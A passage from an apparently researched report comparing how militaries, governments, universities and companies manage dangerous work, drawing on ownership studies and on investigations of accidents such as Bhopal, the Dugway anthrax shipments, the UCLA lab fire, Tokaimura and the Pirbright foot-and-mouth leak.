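The US Army has handled chemical weapons carelessly at some times and very carefully at others. In the 1960s it disposed of some by sinking them at sea in old ships. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near its proving ground at Dugway, Utah, shortly after a nerve agent test. By the time it began destroying its main stockpile of roughly 30,000 tons in 1990, Congress had ordered it to give workers, the public and the environment the greatest possible protection. Contractors ran most of the destruction plants, states issued permits, and outside scientists reviewed the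 work.

Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon in the declared US chemical stockpile, a rocket filled with sarin, in July 2023. The plants had small leaks and a few workers were exposed, but no one is known to have died from the agents during the program, which is impressive for material that can kill in tiny doses. The program took 33 years, cost tens of billions of dollars and ended 11 years after the extended treaty deadline. Like the Navy's submarine safety program, it existed for safety, and no competitor could gain by finishing first. Its record is therefore weaker evidence of how an army would behave in a race for a new weapon.

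The worst industrial accident happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, on the night of December 2, 1984. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid, and the reaction released about 40 tons of gas over crowded neighborhoods. The tank's refrigeration was off, a flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the equipment meant to neutralize the gas could not handle the release. Thousands of people died, and more than half a million reported injuries. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, but sabotage would not explain why so many safeguards were unavailable.

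Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal was losing money before the 1984 gas leak, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, less than $1,000 for each person reported injured. The case fits the prediction that firms spend too little on preventing catastrophes when others will suffer most of the harm.

The same company had behaved differently at Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee that it ran for the US government. When uranium solution leaked into a drum there in 1958 and went critical, an alarm sounded almost at once and everyone left. McLaughlin and colleagues credit the evacuation plan with saving at least one life. In Bhopal, most residents had no useful warning and did not know what to do. The two sites had the same parent company, but the customer, the regulator and the money available for safety all differed. One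 accident at each site is not enough to isolate the cause.

Most industrial plants never have a release comparable to Bhopal's, but the disaster matters because of its scale. A plant may store tons of a highly poisonous chemical beside a city, while a university laboratory seldom has more than a few liters of anything so toxic. A comparison that gives every accident equal weight would hide this difference.

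### Are academic laboratories 11 times as dangerous?

The claim mentioned earlier, that researchers are 11 times more likely to be hurt in academic laboratories than in industrial ones, comes from a 2013 letter to *Chemical & Engineering News*. William Banholzer, a former Dow executive who co-wrote the letter, later explained the arithmetic in an email that Turse (2016) shared in *Source of the OSHA statement*, a discussion among chemical safety specialists. Universities had 2.1 cases of injury or illness per 100 full-time workers in a year and Dow had about 0.19, a ratio of about 11.

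Neither figure measures laboratories alone. According to a correction that the magazine added three years after the letter, reproduced in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* (Chemjobber, 2016), the university figure covers whole institutions, including dining halls and groundskeeping, and may leave out injured students. The Dow figure includes its factories. Jyllian Kemsley, an editor at the magazine, had questioned the claim soon after it appeared. In a message to the same discussion group, quoted in *Source of the OSHA statement* (Schroeder, 2016), Kemsley reported that Dow's research laboratories had about the same rate as the rest of the company. The Dow figure may therefore be roughly right for laboratories, but the university figure could be far too high or too low.

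Dow was also an unusually safe company. Banholzer recalled that DuPont and Corning had higher rates, though still well below those of universities. American private employers averaged about 3.3 cases per 100 workers in 2013, so the same method would make universities look safer than the average firm. In an exchange that Schroeder forwarded, Robin Izzo, who directed safety at Princeton, wrote that several universities had found rates close to those of Dow or DuPont, and sometimes lower. Those rates also cover whole universities, so they cannot settle the question either.

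An older version of the claim has even less evidence to support it. A laboratory safety handbook from 1995 put the academic accident rate at 10 to 50 times the industrial one. In 2003, Benjamin Owens, a safety specialist at the University of Nevada, asked James Kaufman, the head of a laboratory safety institute, about the figure. Kaufman thought the handbook was probably repeating his own estimate. His estimate at the time was 10 to 100 times, and it did not come from any single set of data. A 2009 article in *Slate* attributed a ratio of "hundreds of times" to him. When a chemist asked again in 2016, Kaufman said the number was based only on an estimate he had made many years before.

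The evidence does not support any particular multiple, but industrial laboratories may still be safer than university ones. In the 2012 survey, company researchers reported better safety habits. A specialist who had represented workers in both settings wrote in *Source of the OSHA statement* that industrial laboratories were "way ahead", but acknowledged having no statistics. Scientific American's *Why does lab safety look different to chemists in academia* suggests one reason. A professor may have only a couple of colleagues who understand the work well enough to recognize its dangers, and those colleagues have no authority over the laboratory.

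Better injury counts would need honest reports from both firms and universities. In *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, Prpich and Unnerstall (2022) describe their own chemical engineering department at the University of Virginia. It had more than 20 faculty members but received only about three reports of incidents or near misses a year. Although the department had gone 30 years without a major accident, they concluded that its safety program needed an overhaul. They also point out that academic experiments are small and intermittent, which limits how much harm they can do. A student may be more likely than an industrial chemist to work without goggles, but is much less likely to work near a chemical tank that could poison people across a city.

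## Statistical studies of public and private ownership

A chemical company and a university chemistry department differ in work, size and equipment as well as ownership, so their raw accident counts are poor evidence about the effect of ownership. Economists and political scientists get better evidence by comparing facilities that do the same job for different owners, or by following the same facility before and after a sale. Both methods remove many of these other differences.

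Comparisons of how well public and private owners comply with American water law depend on the type and size of the facilities compared. In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst (2001) found that governments owned 67 percent of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act in 1998. But governments also owned 63 percent of all major facilities. Nearly all of theirs were sewage plants, while most private polluters did other work. For drinking water, about 13 percent of private community systems were in serious breach of the rules, compared with 10 percent of those owned by local governments. Davies and Probst attributed much of this difference to size, because government systems tend to be larger and can afford more expertise. When two political scientists later compared only large systems and adjusted for size, they found that public ones broke the rules more often.

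### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) is the largest comparison of public and private owners under the same safety and pollution rules. It covers nearly every large power plant, hospital and water utility that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates under two laws.

| | Power plants | Hospitals | Water utilities serving 10,000 people or more |
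|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Clean Air Act | Clean Air Act | Safe Drinking Water Act |
| Years | 2000–2011 | 2000–2011 | 2010–2013 |
| Private | 2,756 | 823 | 480 |
| Public | 346 | 186 | 3,797 |
| Federal facilities among the public ones | 15 | 49 | 73 |
| Total | 3,102 | 1,009 | 4,277 |

Konisky and Teodoro used regression, a statistical method that estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding others constant. They adjusted for each facility's size, its violations and penalties in the previous year, the state where it was located, and local poverty, income and unemployment. For water utilities, they also adjusted for their water source, since a river is easier to pollute than a deep well.

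| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Could chance easily explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking Clean Air Act rules in a given year | 9% more likely | No |
| High-priority air violation in a given year | 20% more likely | No |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | No |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | No |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | About 1% less likely | Yes |
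| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | No |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | Yes |

The absolute differences are small. In a typical year, about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules, and public ownership added about one percentage point. A public water utility had about 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, or about one extra violation every 50 years.

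The largest gap was in monitoring violations, which are failures to take, test or report water samples as the law requires. Konisky and Teodoro consider these better evidence about management than health violations are, because a utility can exceed a contamination limit through bad luck with its water source. Monitoring violations are also more closely related to safety culture, since they reflect how staff treat a routine precaution that seldom seems urgent.

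They argue that public agencies find it harder to comply with regulations and risk less by breaking them. A private utility can usually recover the price of new equipment from its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. Regulators also find it harder to punish other governments. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and a regulator cannot realistically close a town's only water supplier or shut down the US Navy. Public agencies also have allies in legislatures. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam.

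The evidence that publicly owned facilities commit more violations is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them leniently. Only one of the three differences in punishment was statistically clear. The drinking-water estimate is compatible with odds of formal action anywhere from 46 percent lower to 13 percent higher for public utilities, so it does not settle the question. Difficulty raising money could lead public facilities to commit more violations even if regulators treated all facilities equally.

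Some public facilities may also have harder jobs, because governments often run the hospitals and utilities that no private owner wants. Adjusting for local poverty may not fully account for this. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility in the federal air data, public ones still had more violations, but chance could explain the difference. An earlier study of drinking water concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results mostly agree with theirs.

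Underreporting probably does not explain the gap. Federal auditors found in 2011 that states had not reported some drinking-water violations to the EPA, but Konisky and Teodoro expect that any favoritism would protect public utilities, which would make the real gap larger than the measured one. Konisky cautioned against treating the study as a simple case for privatization, which can reduce accountability, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*.

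### Federal nuclear sites

The sites where the United States made nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. Davies and Probst, of the research institute Resources for the Future, called them the worst hazardous waste problem in the country. A federal group estimated in 1995 that cleaning up the Department of Energy's most contaminated sites would cost $200 billion to $350 billion over 75 years.

By June 1999, the EPA counted all cleanup work as finished or under way at 17 of the 166 federal sites on its national priority list (10 percent), compared with 201 of the 430 private ones (47 percent). The two groups are hard to compare because few private sites resemble Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for decades. Davies and Probst acknowledged that complexity might explain the delay. But they had also studied the Department of Energy's cleanup program closely, and blamed weak management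 and accountability more than a lack of money.

The law gave outsiders little power over these sites. The Department of Justice, which represents most federal agencies in court, did not let one agency sue another, so the EPA could not sue the Department of Energy. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal facilities for past violations of two major pollution laws, though Congress soon changed one of them to allow such fines. A clear military example of the political protection that Konisky and Teodoro describe came in 1999, when Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, angry about a penalty against an Army base in his state, inserted a provision in a spending law that barred the Defense Department from paying environmental penalties without Congress's specific approval.

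The military's attitude may have improved by then. An EPA official told Davies and Probst that the Defense and Energy departments had "routinely refused" 10 or 15 years earlier to accept that hazardous waste law applied to them, but had since mostly stopped. Governments also did no worse than private owners on serious hazardous waste violations. They owned just under 13 percent of the facilities that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste, and about 12 percent of those with the most serious violations.

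Contractors handled the day-to-day operations of many of the weapons sites, so the contamination does not reflect government management alone. Davies and Probst wanted researchers to test whether publicly owned, privately operated plants follow the rules better than government-run plants. The answer would help classify organizations such as Los Alamos, but Davies and Probst's data could not provide it.

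### Reactors that changed hands

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. Regulators had let the utilities recover most of their costs from customers. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, kept whatever they saved and lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped. Because most of the sellers were already private companies, the sales can show whether a stronger profit motive makes a private owner less safe, but not how public and private owners compare.

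Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied the sales with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. These invented figures for emergency shutdowns per reactor per year show how it works:

| | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
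| Reactors that utilities sold | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reactors that utilities kept | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.3 |

Shutdowns fell by 0.5 at the sold reactors and by 0.2 at reactors that never changed hands, perhaps because of better equipment or stricter regulators. Subtracting the second fall from the first leaves an estimated effect of −0.3 for the change in ownership. The method allows for the sold reactors having been worse to begin with, but it assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the sales. If utilities had mostly sold reactors that were already improving faster than the rest, the estimate would overstate the benefit of new ownership.

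Hausman reports that the sold reactors saw declines, relative to the others, in fires, serious enforcement actions by the federal regulator, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare. Other economists found that the sold reactors produced considerably more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more incidents.

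Hausman's explanation is that safety incidents can shut a reactor for a long time. An independent producer then loses all the profit it would have made, so it has a strong reason to maintain the plant well. This incentive depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. INPO, the industry's own inspection body, also continued to supervise the reactors. Hausman warned that the incentive might disappear at a plant about to close permanently, since its owner would have few future profits to protect.

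Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the results for emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, they found that the sales had a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. The effect was consistently insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Half the sales had happened by 2001, so a real benefit of new ownership should have been visible well before 2008.

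Hausman's *Comment* (2019), a two-page reply in the same issue, addressed their criticisms. The replication did not cover fires or radiation exposure, so it does not challenge those results, but it weakens the case that the sales made reactors safer. Hausman's 2013 summary of the research had been more cautious, reporting no evidence that safety got worse and some improvement on certain measures. Both sides' results are compatible with the first part of that conclusion, which is still useful evidence against the idea that profit-seeking owners inevitably neglect safety, at least where a strict regulator can stop them from earning anything.

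Evidence from other industries is mixed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes case studies of railways and British electricity companies after deregulation. Both industries cut their workforces sharply, which raised concerns about tired staff and overtime. But in some cases competition led companies to spend more on maintenance, because breakdowns had become more expensive.

### Financial pressure inside firms

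Firms also differ from one another, and a firm can become more or less careful as its finances change. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the listed companies that owned them. They expected firms short of money to cut safety spending early, because training and maintenance cost money now and prevent injuries only later.

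An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's debt relative to its assets, roughly the gap between an average firm and a fairly indebted one, was associated with about 5.6 percent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 percent more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Injury rates were related to earlier debt but not to later debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

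Bad management could still explain why firms with more debt have more injuries. To address this, Cohn and Wardlaw used difference-in-differences on three events that changed some firms' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax break on bringing foreign profits home, the financial crisis that began in 2007, and large swings in the price of oil. Each event affected different firms. Injury rates generally fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that an increase of one standard deviation in cash flow would reduce a firm's injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent. A hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in all three events, so the evidence that money affects safety is fairly strong.

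In contrast, a 2003 study found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that firms can cut safety spending without breaking a rule. But lenders seem to add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened when firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs.

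Shareholders' expectations can have a similar effect. Stock market analysts forecast listed companies' earnings, and a company's share price can drop sharply if its earnings fall even slightly short. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared firms that met or barely beat their forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Firms that barely succeed are more likely to have made a special effort to do so. The data covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to an article reposted by Metroforensics (2017). OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that just made their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. After adjustment for other factors, the injury rate at firms that just made their forecasts was still 5 to 15 percent higher.

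Injuries were more common where these firms had cut spending that could include training and supervision, and where each worker produced more. This fits the idea that managers cut safety spending and rush their staff to meet a forecast. However, a sudden rise in orders could also help a firm meet its forecast and lead to more injuries, in which case pressure to meet the forecast would not be the cause. The results are still a reason to watch AI companies that are preparing to list their shares.

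Caskey and Ozel report that the link between pressure to meet earnings expectations and workplace injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records, so a defense contractor may have a commercial reason to resist that pressure if the government checks its record.

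Extra money can make work safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it comes with a reason to produce more. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and safety violations increased, because stopping work for safety meant losing more valuable output. When a mine gained cash without any new reason to produce more, injuries fell. A firm in a booming market can therefore neglect safety even when it has plenty of money to spend on it.

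### When investors take a company private

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them later at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries per employee fell after such purchases by 11 to 15 percent relative to the earlier average, although research on debt suggests that they should rise. The study traced 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted through at least the fourth.

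The fall in injuries probably does not reflect less honest reporting, because government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations after the purchases. Injuries fell less where the new owners had borrowed more, which agrees with the earlier findings on debt. They fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose large shareholders traded often. Escaping pressure for short-term results may therefore have helped, though Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Executives they interviewed mentioned closer monitoring and a return to the company's main business.

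*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety when presenting their results. Outside attention may make managers more careful in general, even though they are more likely to cut corners when they are about to miss a target.

Private equity seems to have had a different effect on hospital patients. HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off* describes a study in which patient safety worsened after private equity firms bought hospitals between 2009 and 2019. The researchers suspected that staff shortages were the cause. Death rates were slightly lower than at comparison hospitals, possibly because the purchased hospitals treated younger patients. A change of owner can evidently make workers safer in one industry and the public less safe in another,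 so staff injury rates are an unreliable guide to the danger an organization poses to everyone else.

### Where militaries and universities fit

None of these studies separates military facilities from other public ones. Konisky and Teodoro's sample includes 137 federal facilities, and some of the 73 federal water utilities probably supply military bases. They also found the gap in drinking-water violations when they looked at federal agencies separately. This is modest evidence that armed forces follow environmental rules less well than private companies do. It is weaker evidence about how they handle weapons or reactors, because clean drinking water is seldom a commander's main concern, and the US Navy could neglect a base's water samples but still run its reactors carefully.

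Universities are even harder to identify in the data. Hospitals owned by state universities count as public, while those owned by private universities count as private, along with for-profit hospitals. If Konisky and Teodoro's explanation of the gap is right, public universities should break safety rules somewhat more often than private ones, because regulators can punish private universities more easily, but their study did not test this. The research on injuries covers companies, mostly listed ones, so we cannot tell from it how universities react when their budgets shrink, although they presumably face a similar temptation to postpone maintenance.

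In these studies, differences in ownership or financial pressure typically changed rates of violations and injuries by 5 to 30 percent. Ownership could matter more in biology laboratories than in power plants. But if its effect is similarly small, it explains little of the ninefold gap between universities and private firms in Canada's register of laboratory exposures.

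## What accident investigations found in seven laboratories and plants

If ownership has only a modest average effect on safety, much of the difference between organizations must come from how each one works. Accident investigators can examine this closely because they interview staff, read internal documents and test equipment. Seven cases have useful public records: two at US Army laboratories, two at universities, two at companies, and one at a site that a public institute and a company shared.

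These cases cannot show which type of institution has more accidents. Governments usually investigate after a death, public alarm or a scandal, so the cases are not a representative sample. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, for example, examines one accident in detail, although the board had gathered preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001.

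### Live anthrax from Dugway

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah grew anthrax bacteria, treated the spores with gamma radiation to kill them and sent them to laboratories developing defenses against biological weapons. Dead spores are exempt from the select agent rules, so ordinary laboratories could use them. In May 2015 a private company found live spores in a shipment.

According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had prepared 86 batches of anthrax spores since 2004 and certified every one as dead. Of the 33 batches still in stock, 17 contained live spores. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Congress's auditors at the GAO counted 575 shipments. The concentrations were low, and no one seems to have fallen ill.

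Certifying a batch as dead is hard because the laboratory must leave some of it untested to ship. Suppose that ten spores survive in a batch and the laboratory tests a random 5 percent of it. The chance that the tested portion contains none of the ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so even a perfect test would pass the batch more often than not. The Army's investigators also found that nobody had scientifically validated the radiation doses or the tests, and that each military laboratory used its own.

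In July 2015, Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's first reviewers thought Dugway's staff had followed their procedures correctly and that the procedures were at fault. Five months later, the Army's investigators described a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008. They found that staff had not always followed the rules and that some had manipulated or carelessly prepared the certificates. Incidents between 2007 and 2011 had involved anthrax, the nerve agent VX and botulinum toxin, according to Task & Purpose. Dugway's leaders had blamed outsiders for mishaps or played them down in reports to headquarters.

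Official inspections had missed all this. Laboratories knew when inspectors were coming, prepared extensively and tended to cut back their work during the visit. The inspectors checked paperwork and cleanliness but did not review how Dugway killed its spores. Army and Navy laboratories also answered to four separate chains of command, which made it harder to share data or agree on one method.

The investigators did not conclude that complacency caused the shipments. A more careful laboratory using the same unproven method might also have sent out live spores, but it would probably have investigated its earlier mishaps and might have discovered the problem sooner.

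The Pentagon stopped shipments of inactivated anthrax, and the CDC suspended Dugway's permission to work with any select agent. The deputy defense secretary called the affair "a massive institutional failure" (U.S. Forces Korea, *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'*, 2015). The Army's investigators recommended holding 12 people accountable. One, a brigadier general, had "repeatedly deflected blame", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

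By 2018 the Army had made progress on its investigators' 35 recommendations. But *Dugway Under Scrutiny Again Over Handling of Deadly Toxins* (2017) describes a review that found incomplete controls on chemical agents at Dugway and a contractor's facility, and proper controls at two other Army sites. Because controls differed among Army sites, Dugway's problems probably had more to do with its own management than with military organization in general.

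### Fort Detrick's wastewater

The 2019 suspension at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick followed a breakdown in its waste treatment. Laboratory staff were supposed to disinfect infectious liquids before pouring them down the drain. A separate plant then heated the wastewater to kill anything that remained. That plant dated from 1953, and the Army kept using it because its replacement, which cost more than $30 million, had failed beyond repair in 2016. The old plant's basement tanks leaked at the top, and workers tried to keep them only about half full.

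*Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways*, by the journalist Alison Young, reports that storms flooded the basement in May 2018, and pumps pushed the floodwater into the tanks until waste came out of the cracks. Workers moved some of it to outdoor tanks whose automatic shutoff was not working. On May 25, one of these tanks sprayed 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of unsterilized wastewater onto the ground near an open storm drain. An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, reported the leak that morning. The workers who went to look saw nothing, and the base acted only when the employee sent photographs five days later.

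The Army's institute reported that its tests found no pathogens, but it took only five swabs, about a week after the spill and after rain. No one is known to have been infected, which is more reassuring than the tests.

The institute then switched to treating its wastewater with chemicals, which required new equipment and working practices in the laboratories, according to Army Times (2019). CDC inspectors found that staff were not following some containment procedures. In findings obtained by the television station ABC7, the inspectors reported that one person had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without a respirator while colleagues performed a procedure on a monkey, which the CDC recorded as an exposure. Staff had also propped open a door while removing biohazardous waste, and the institute had not properly checked whether its training worked. The CDC suspended the institute's select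 agent work on July 18, 2019, allowed some of it to resume that November, and restored full operations the following spring.

Nobody has published a single full inquiry into the spill and the suspension, so the organizational cause is partly inferred. Responsibility for the waste was split between the institute, which produced nearly all of it, and the base's public works department, which ran the steam plant. The CDC inspected the plant every year without reporting a problem. The head of the CDC's program, who had previously been in charge of the institute's compliance, told Young he had not known about the leaks.

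Having two treatments may also have made people less careful about each. Between January 2015 and March 2022, the institute checked only once whether its drains contained enough disinfectant, and it did so in empty laboratories. This resembles the shirking that Sagan warned about.

E-mails released by the CDC show that the institute was discussing the schedule of a March 2019 inspection with the inspectors in February. But the inspectors could get around the problem of announced visits by watching video recordings of people at work, and they discovered some of the failures in training this way.

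### Two university chemistry laboratories

On December 29, 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire in air. She was drawing about 53 milliliters into a 60-milliliter syringe. Standard advice was to use a syringe that holds at least twice the amount needed, because the plunger of a nearly full one can slip out. The plunger came out, and the liquid set fire to her clothes. She was wearing a synthetic sweater and no lab coat. She died 18 days later.

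The state's investigator, Baudendistel (2009), concluded in *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report* that nobody had properly trained Sangji. Her professor, Patrick Harran, said a senior researcher had trained her. But the researcher remembered no formal training and did not think he had ever read the manufacturer's instructions. Harran explained that researchers in his field passed such techniques from one generation to the next. Sangji's mistakes resembled the senior researcher's methods, so she may well have learned them from him.

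UCLA's safety office knew that researchers in nearly all the university's laboratories often worked without lab coats, and regarded this "as part of the culture". Its inspectors had noticed the missing coats in Harran's laboratory two months before the fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*. Two other UCLA researchers without coats had suffered burns in the 14 months before the fire, one of them a week before it. When Baudendistel went to interview the one burned earlier, in September 2009, he found the man working at a laboratory bench, still without a lab coat.

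Before joining UCLA, Sangji worked briefly for a drug company, Norac Pharma, which supervised her closely and did not let her work independently because she had so little laboratory experience. Within three months at UCLA, she was handling a far more dangerous liquid alone. One person's experience is weak evidence about two sectors, but it fits the survey finding that companies standardize safety habits more than universities do.

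UCLA disputed the state's account. In the Los Angeles Times' *Report faults professor, UCLA in death of lab assistant* (2012), a vice chancellor said that Sangji was well trained and had chosen not to use the protective gear available. Prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with felonies. Both reached agreements that avoided a trial, and a court later dismissed the charges against Harran.

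UCLA accepted an earlier state fine of $31,875, according to the Daily Bruin (2009). That was about 1 percent of the $3.2 million it had given Harran to set up the laboratory, so the fine alone gave it little financial reason to change. The death and the criminal case were probably stronger reasons. UCLA bought flame-resistant coats, tightened training and inspections, and founded the center that later commissioned the 2012 survey of scientists.

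At Texas Tech University, chemists were making explosive compounds for a research program on detecting them. The two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch, but told only some of their students. Other students thought 200 or 300 milligrams was acceptable. Two students needed enough material for several tests, so they made a single batch of about 10 grams, 100 times the limit. Small amounts had not exploded when wet, and the students assumed a larger amount would behave the same way.

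On January 7, 2010, the older student broke up clumps in the wet compound with a pestle, took off his goggles and walked away. He came back to stir it once more, without the goggles, and it exploded. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

About three years earlier, a student in the same research groups had mixed up units and made 30 grams of another explosive. A principal investigator noticed at a meeting and immediately divided it into safer amounts. The student who was later injured saw this. But nobody reported the near miss outside the groups or put the limit in writing.

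Texas Tech's safety inspectors often found violations in the chemistry laboratories. They reported these to the principal investigator and the department head, but often nothing changed. The inspectors could not close a laboratory, and their office answered to the vice president for finance, who had no authority over research. Some principal investigators thought the inspectors were building a case against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students.

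The Department of Homeland Security funded the work through another university. The funding agreement made the universities responsible for researchers' safety and set no specific rules for explosives. Texas did not extend workplace safety regulations to employees of public universities, so Texas Tech's chemical safety plan was voluntary.

After the explosion, Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money. Homeland Security began requiring safety plans from the university research centers it funds. The program's reviewers recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, based on Navy guidelines, but Texas Tech's principal investigators chose 50. In its follow-up, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2015) judged the university's revised safety plan acceptable.

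### Buckets of uranium at Tokaimura

The Tokaimura accident of September 30, 1999, happened at a plant owned by JCO, a Japanese company that processed nuclear fuel. Workers were preparing uranium for an experimental reactor. The approved method used narrow columns, whose shape prevents a chain reaction. Years earlier, JCO had replaced part of this method with faster mixing in steel buckets and written the change into its manual without the government's approval.

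The crew went further and poured the solution into a wide tank because it was easier to fill and stir. The limit for the tank was 2.4 kilograms of uranium, and they had put in about 16 when a chain reaction began. It continued on and off for 20 hours. Two of the workers died, and 119 people received a radiation dose above one millisievert, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*. One millisievert is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year, so few of the others faced much danger. Officials evacuated about 160 residents and told some 310,000 people to stay indoors.

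The IAEA sent three experts and attributed the accident to "human error and serious breaches of safety principles". This is true but explains little, because almost every problem at a nuclear plant originates in some way in human error, as Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues point out in *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*. It is more useful to ask why the crew thought the tank was safe. They usually handled uranium of much lower enrichment, with which the same shortcut would have been less dangerous, and JCO had taught them little about chain reactions. The company was also under pressure from foreign competitors and had cut staff.

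JCO's managers had therefore approved the first shortcut themselves, and the workers added another. This fits Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance well, because each change saved time and did no visible harm until the crew used more highly enriched uranium in a vessel of the wrong shape.

The regulator had licensed the plant on the assumption that a criticality accident there was not credible, so neither JCO nor the local authorities had prepared for one. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission set up a committee to investigate, and the government passed a law on nuclear emergencies, strengthened inspections and revoked JCO's license. A court later convicted six JCO employees. The American regulator, the NRC, reviewed the case and changed nothing because it judged that its own inspections made a similar accident unlikely.

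### Expired disinfectant in Lanzhou

From July 24 to August 20, 2019, a factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant while making a vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that people can also catch. The disinfectant was supposed to kill bacteria in the exhaust from the fermentation tanks. Live bacteria escaped in the exhaust, and the wind carried them toward a veterinary research institute. Students there began to test positive in November.

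Health officials eventually counted more than 10,000 infected people, so Lanzhou affected by far the most people of the seven cases. They reported no deaths, but brucellosis can cause fever and joint pain that last for months or return. A similar fault killed dozens of people at Sverdlovsk in 1979, when a Soviet military plant released anthrax after workers left out an exhaust filter.

The authorities revoked the factory's license to make brucellosis vaccines, and eight people faced punishment. The authorities' public account identifies the expired disinfectant but hardly explains why staff used it for four weeks. Managers may have been saving money or hurrying to meet orders, or no one may have checked the date. The factory belonged to a company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange but controlled by the Chinese state, so the case is poor evidence about firms that answer mainly to private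 investors.

### Shared drains at Pirbright

Pirbright, in southern England, was the only place in Britain allowed to handle live foot-and-mouth virus, which spreads very easily among cattle, sheep and pigs. The site housed the Institute for Animal Health, a public research laboratory, and Merial, a vaccine company owned by the drug makers Merck and Sanofi-Aventis. A smaller company, Stabilitech, also worked with the virus (Raleigh, 2007, *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings*). In July 2007, the institute was using small amounts of one strain while Merial grew 12,000 liters of it.

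Merial disinfected its waste chemically, which probably left some virus alive. Old pipes, which very likely leaked, then carried the waste to a final treatment plant that the institute ran. Heavy rain fell on July 20, and contractors were working on the ground above the pipes. On August 3, officials confirmed the disease in cattle on a farm about 4.5 kilometers away. Inspectors concluded that contractors' trucks had probably carried contaminated soil off the site. The disease reached eight farms but did not make people ill. Officials slaughtered the herds, and the outbreak cost farmers and the government well over £100 million.

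The *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, led by Spratt (2007), could not prove whether the virus came from Merial or the institute, because both used almost identical stocks. It considered Merial's waste the most likely source. Merial's vaccine buildings were modern, while the institute's laboratories were old and well below the expected standard, but Merial's better buildings gave no protection once the waste had left them.

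Several organizations knew something about the pipes, but none of them replaced them.

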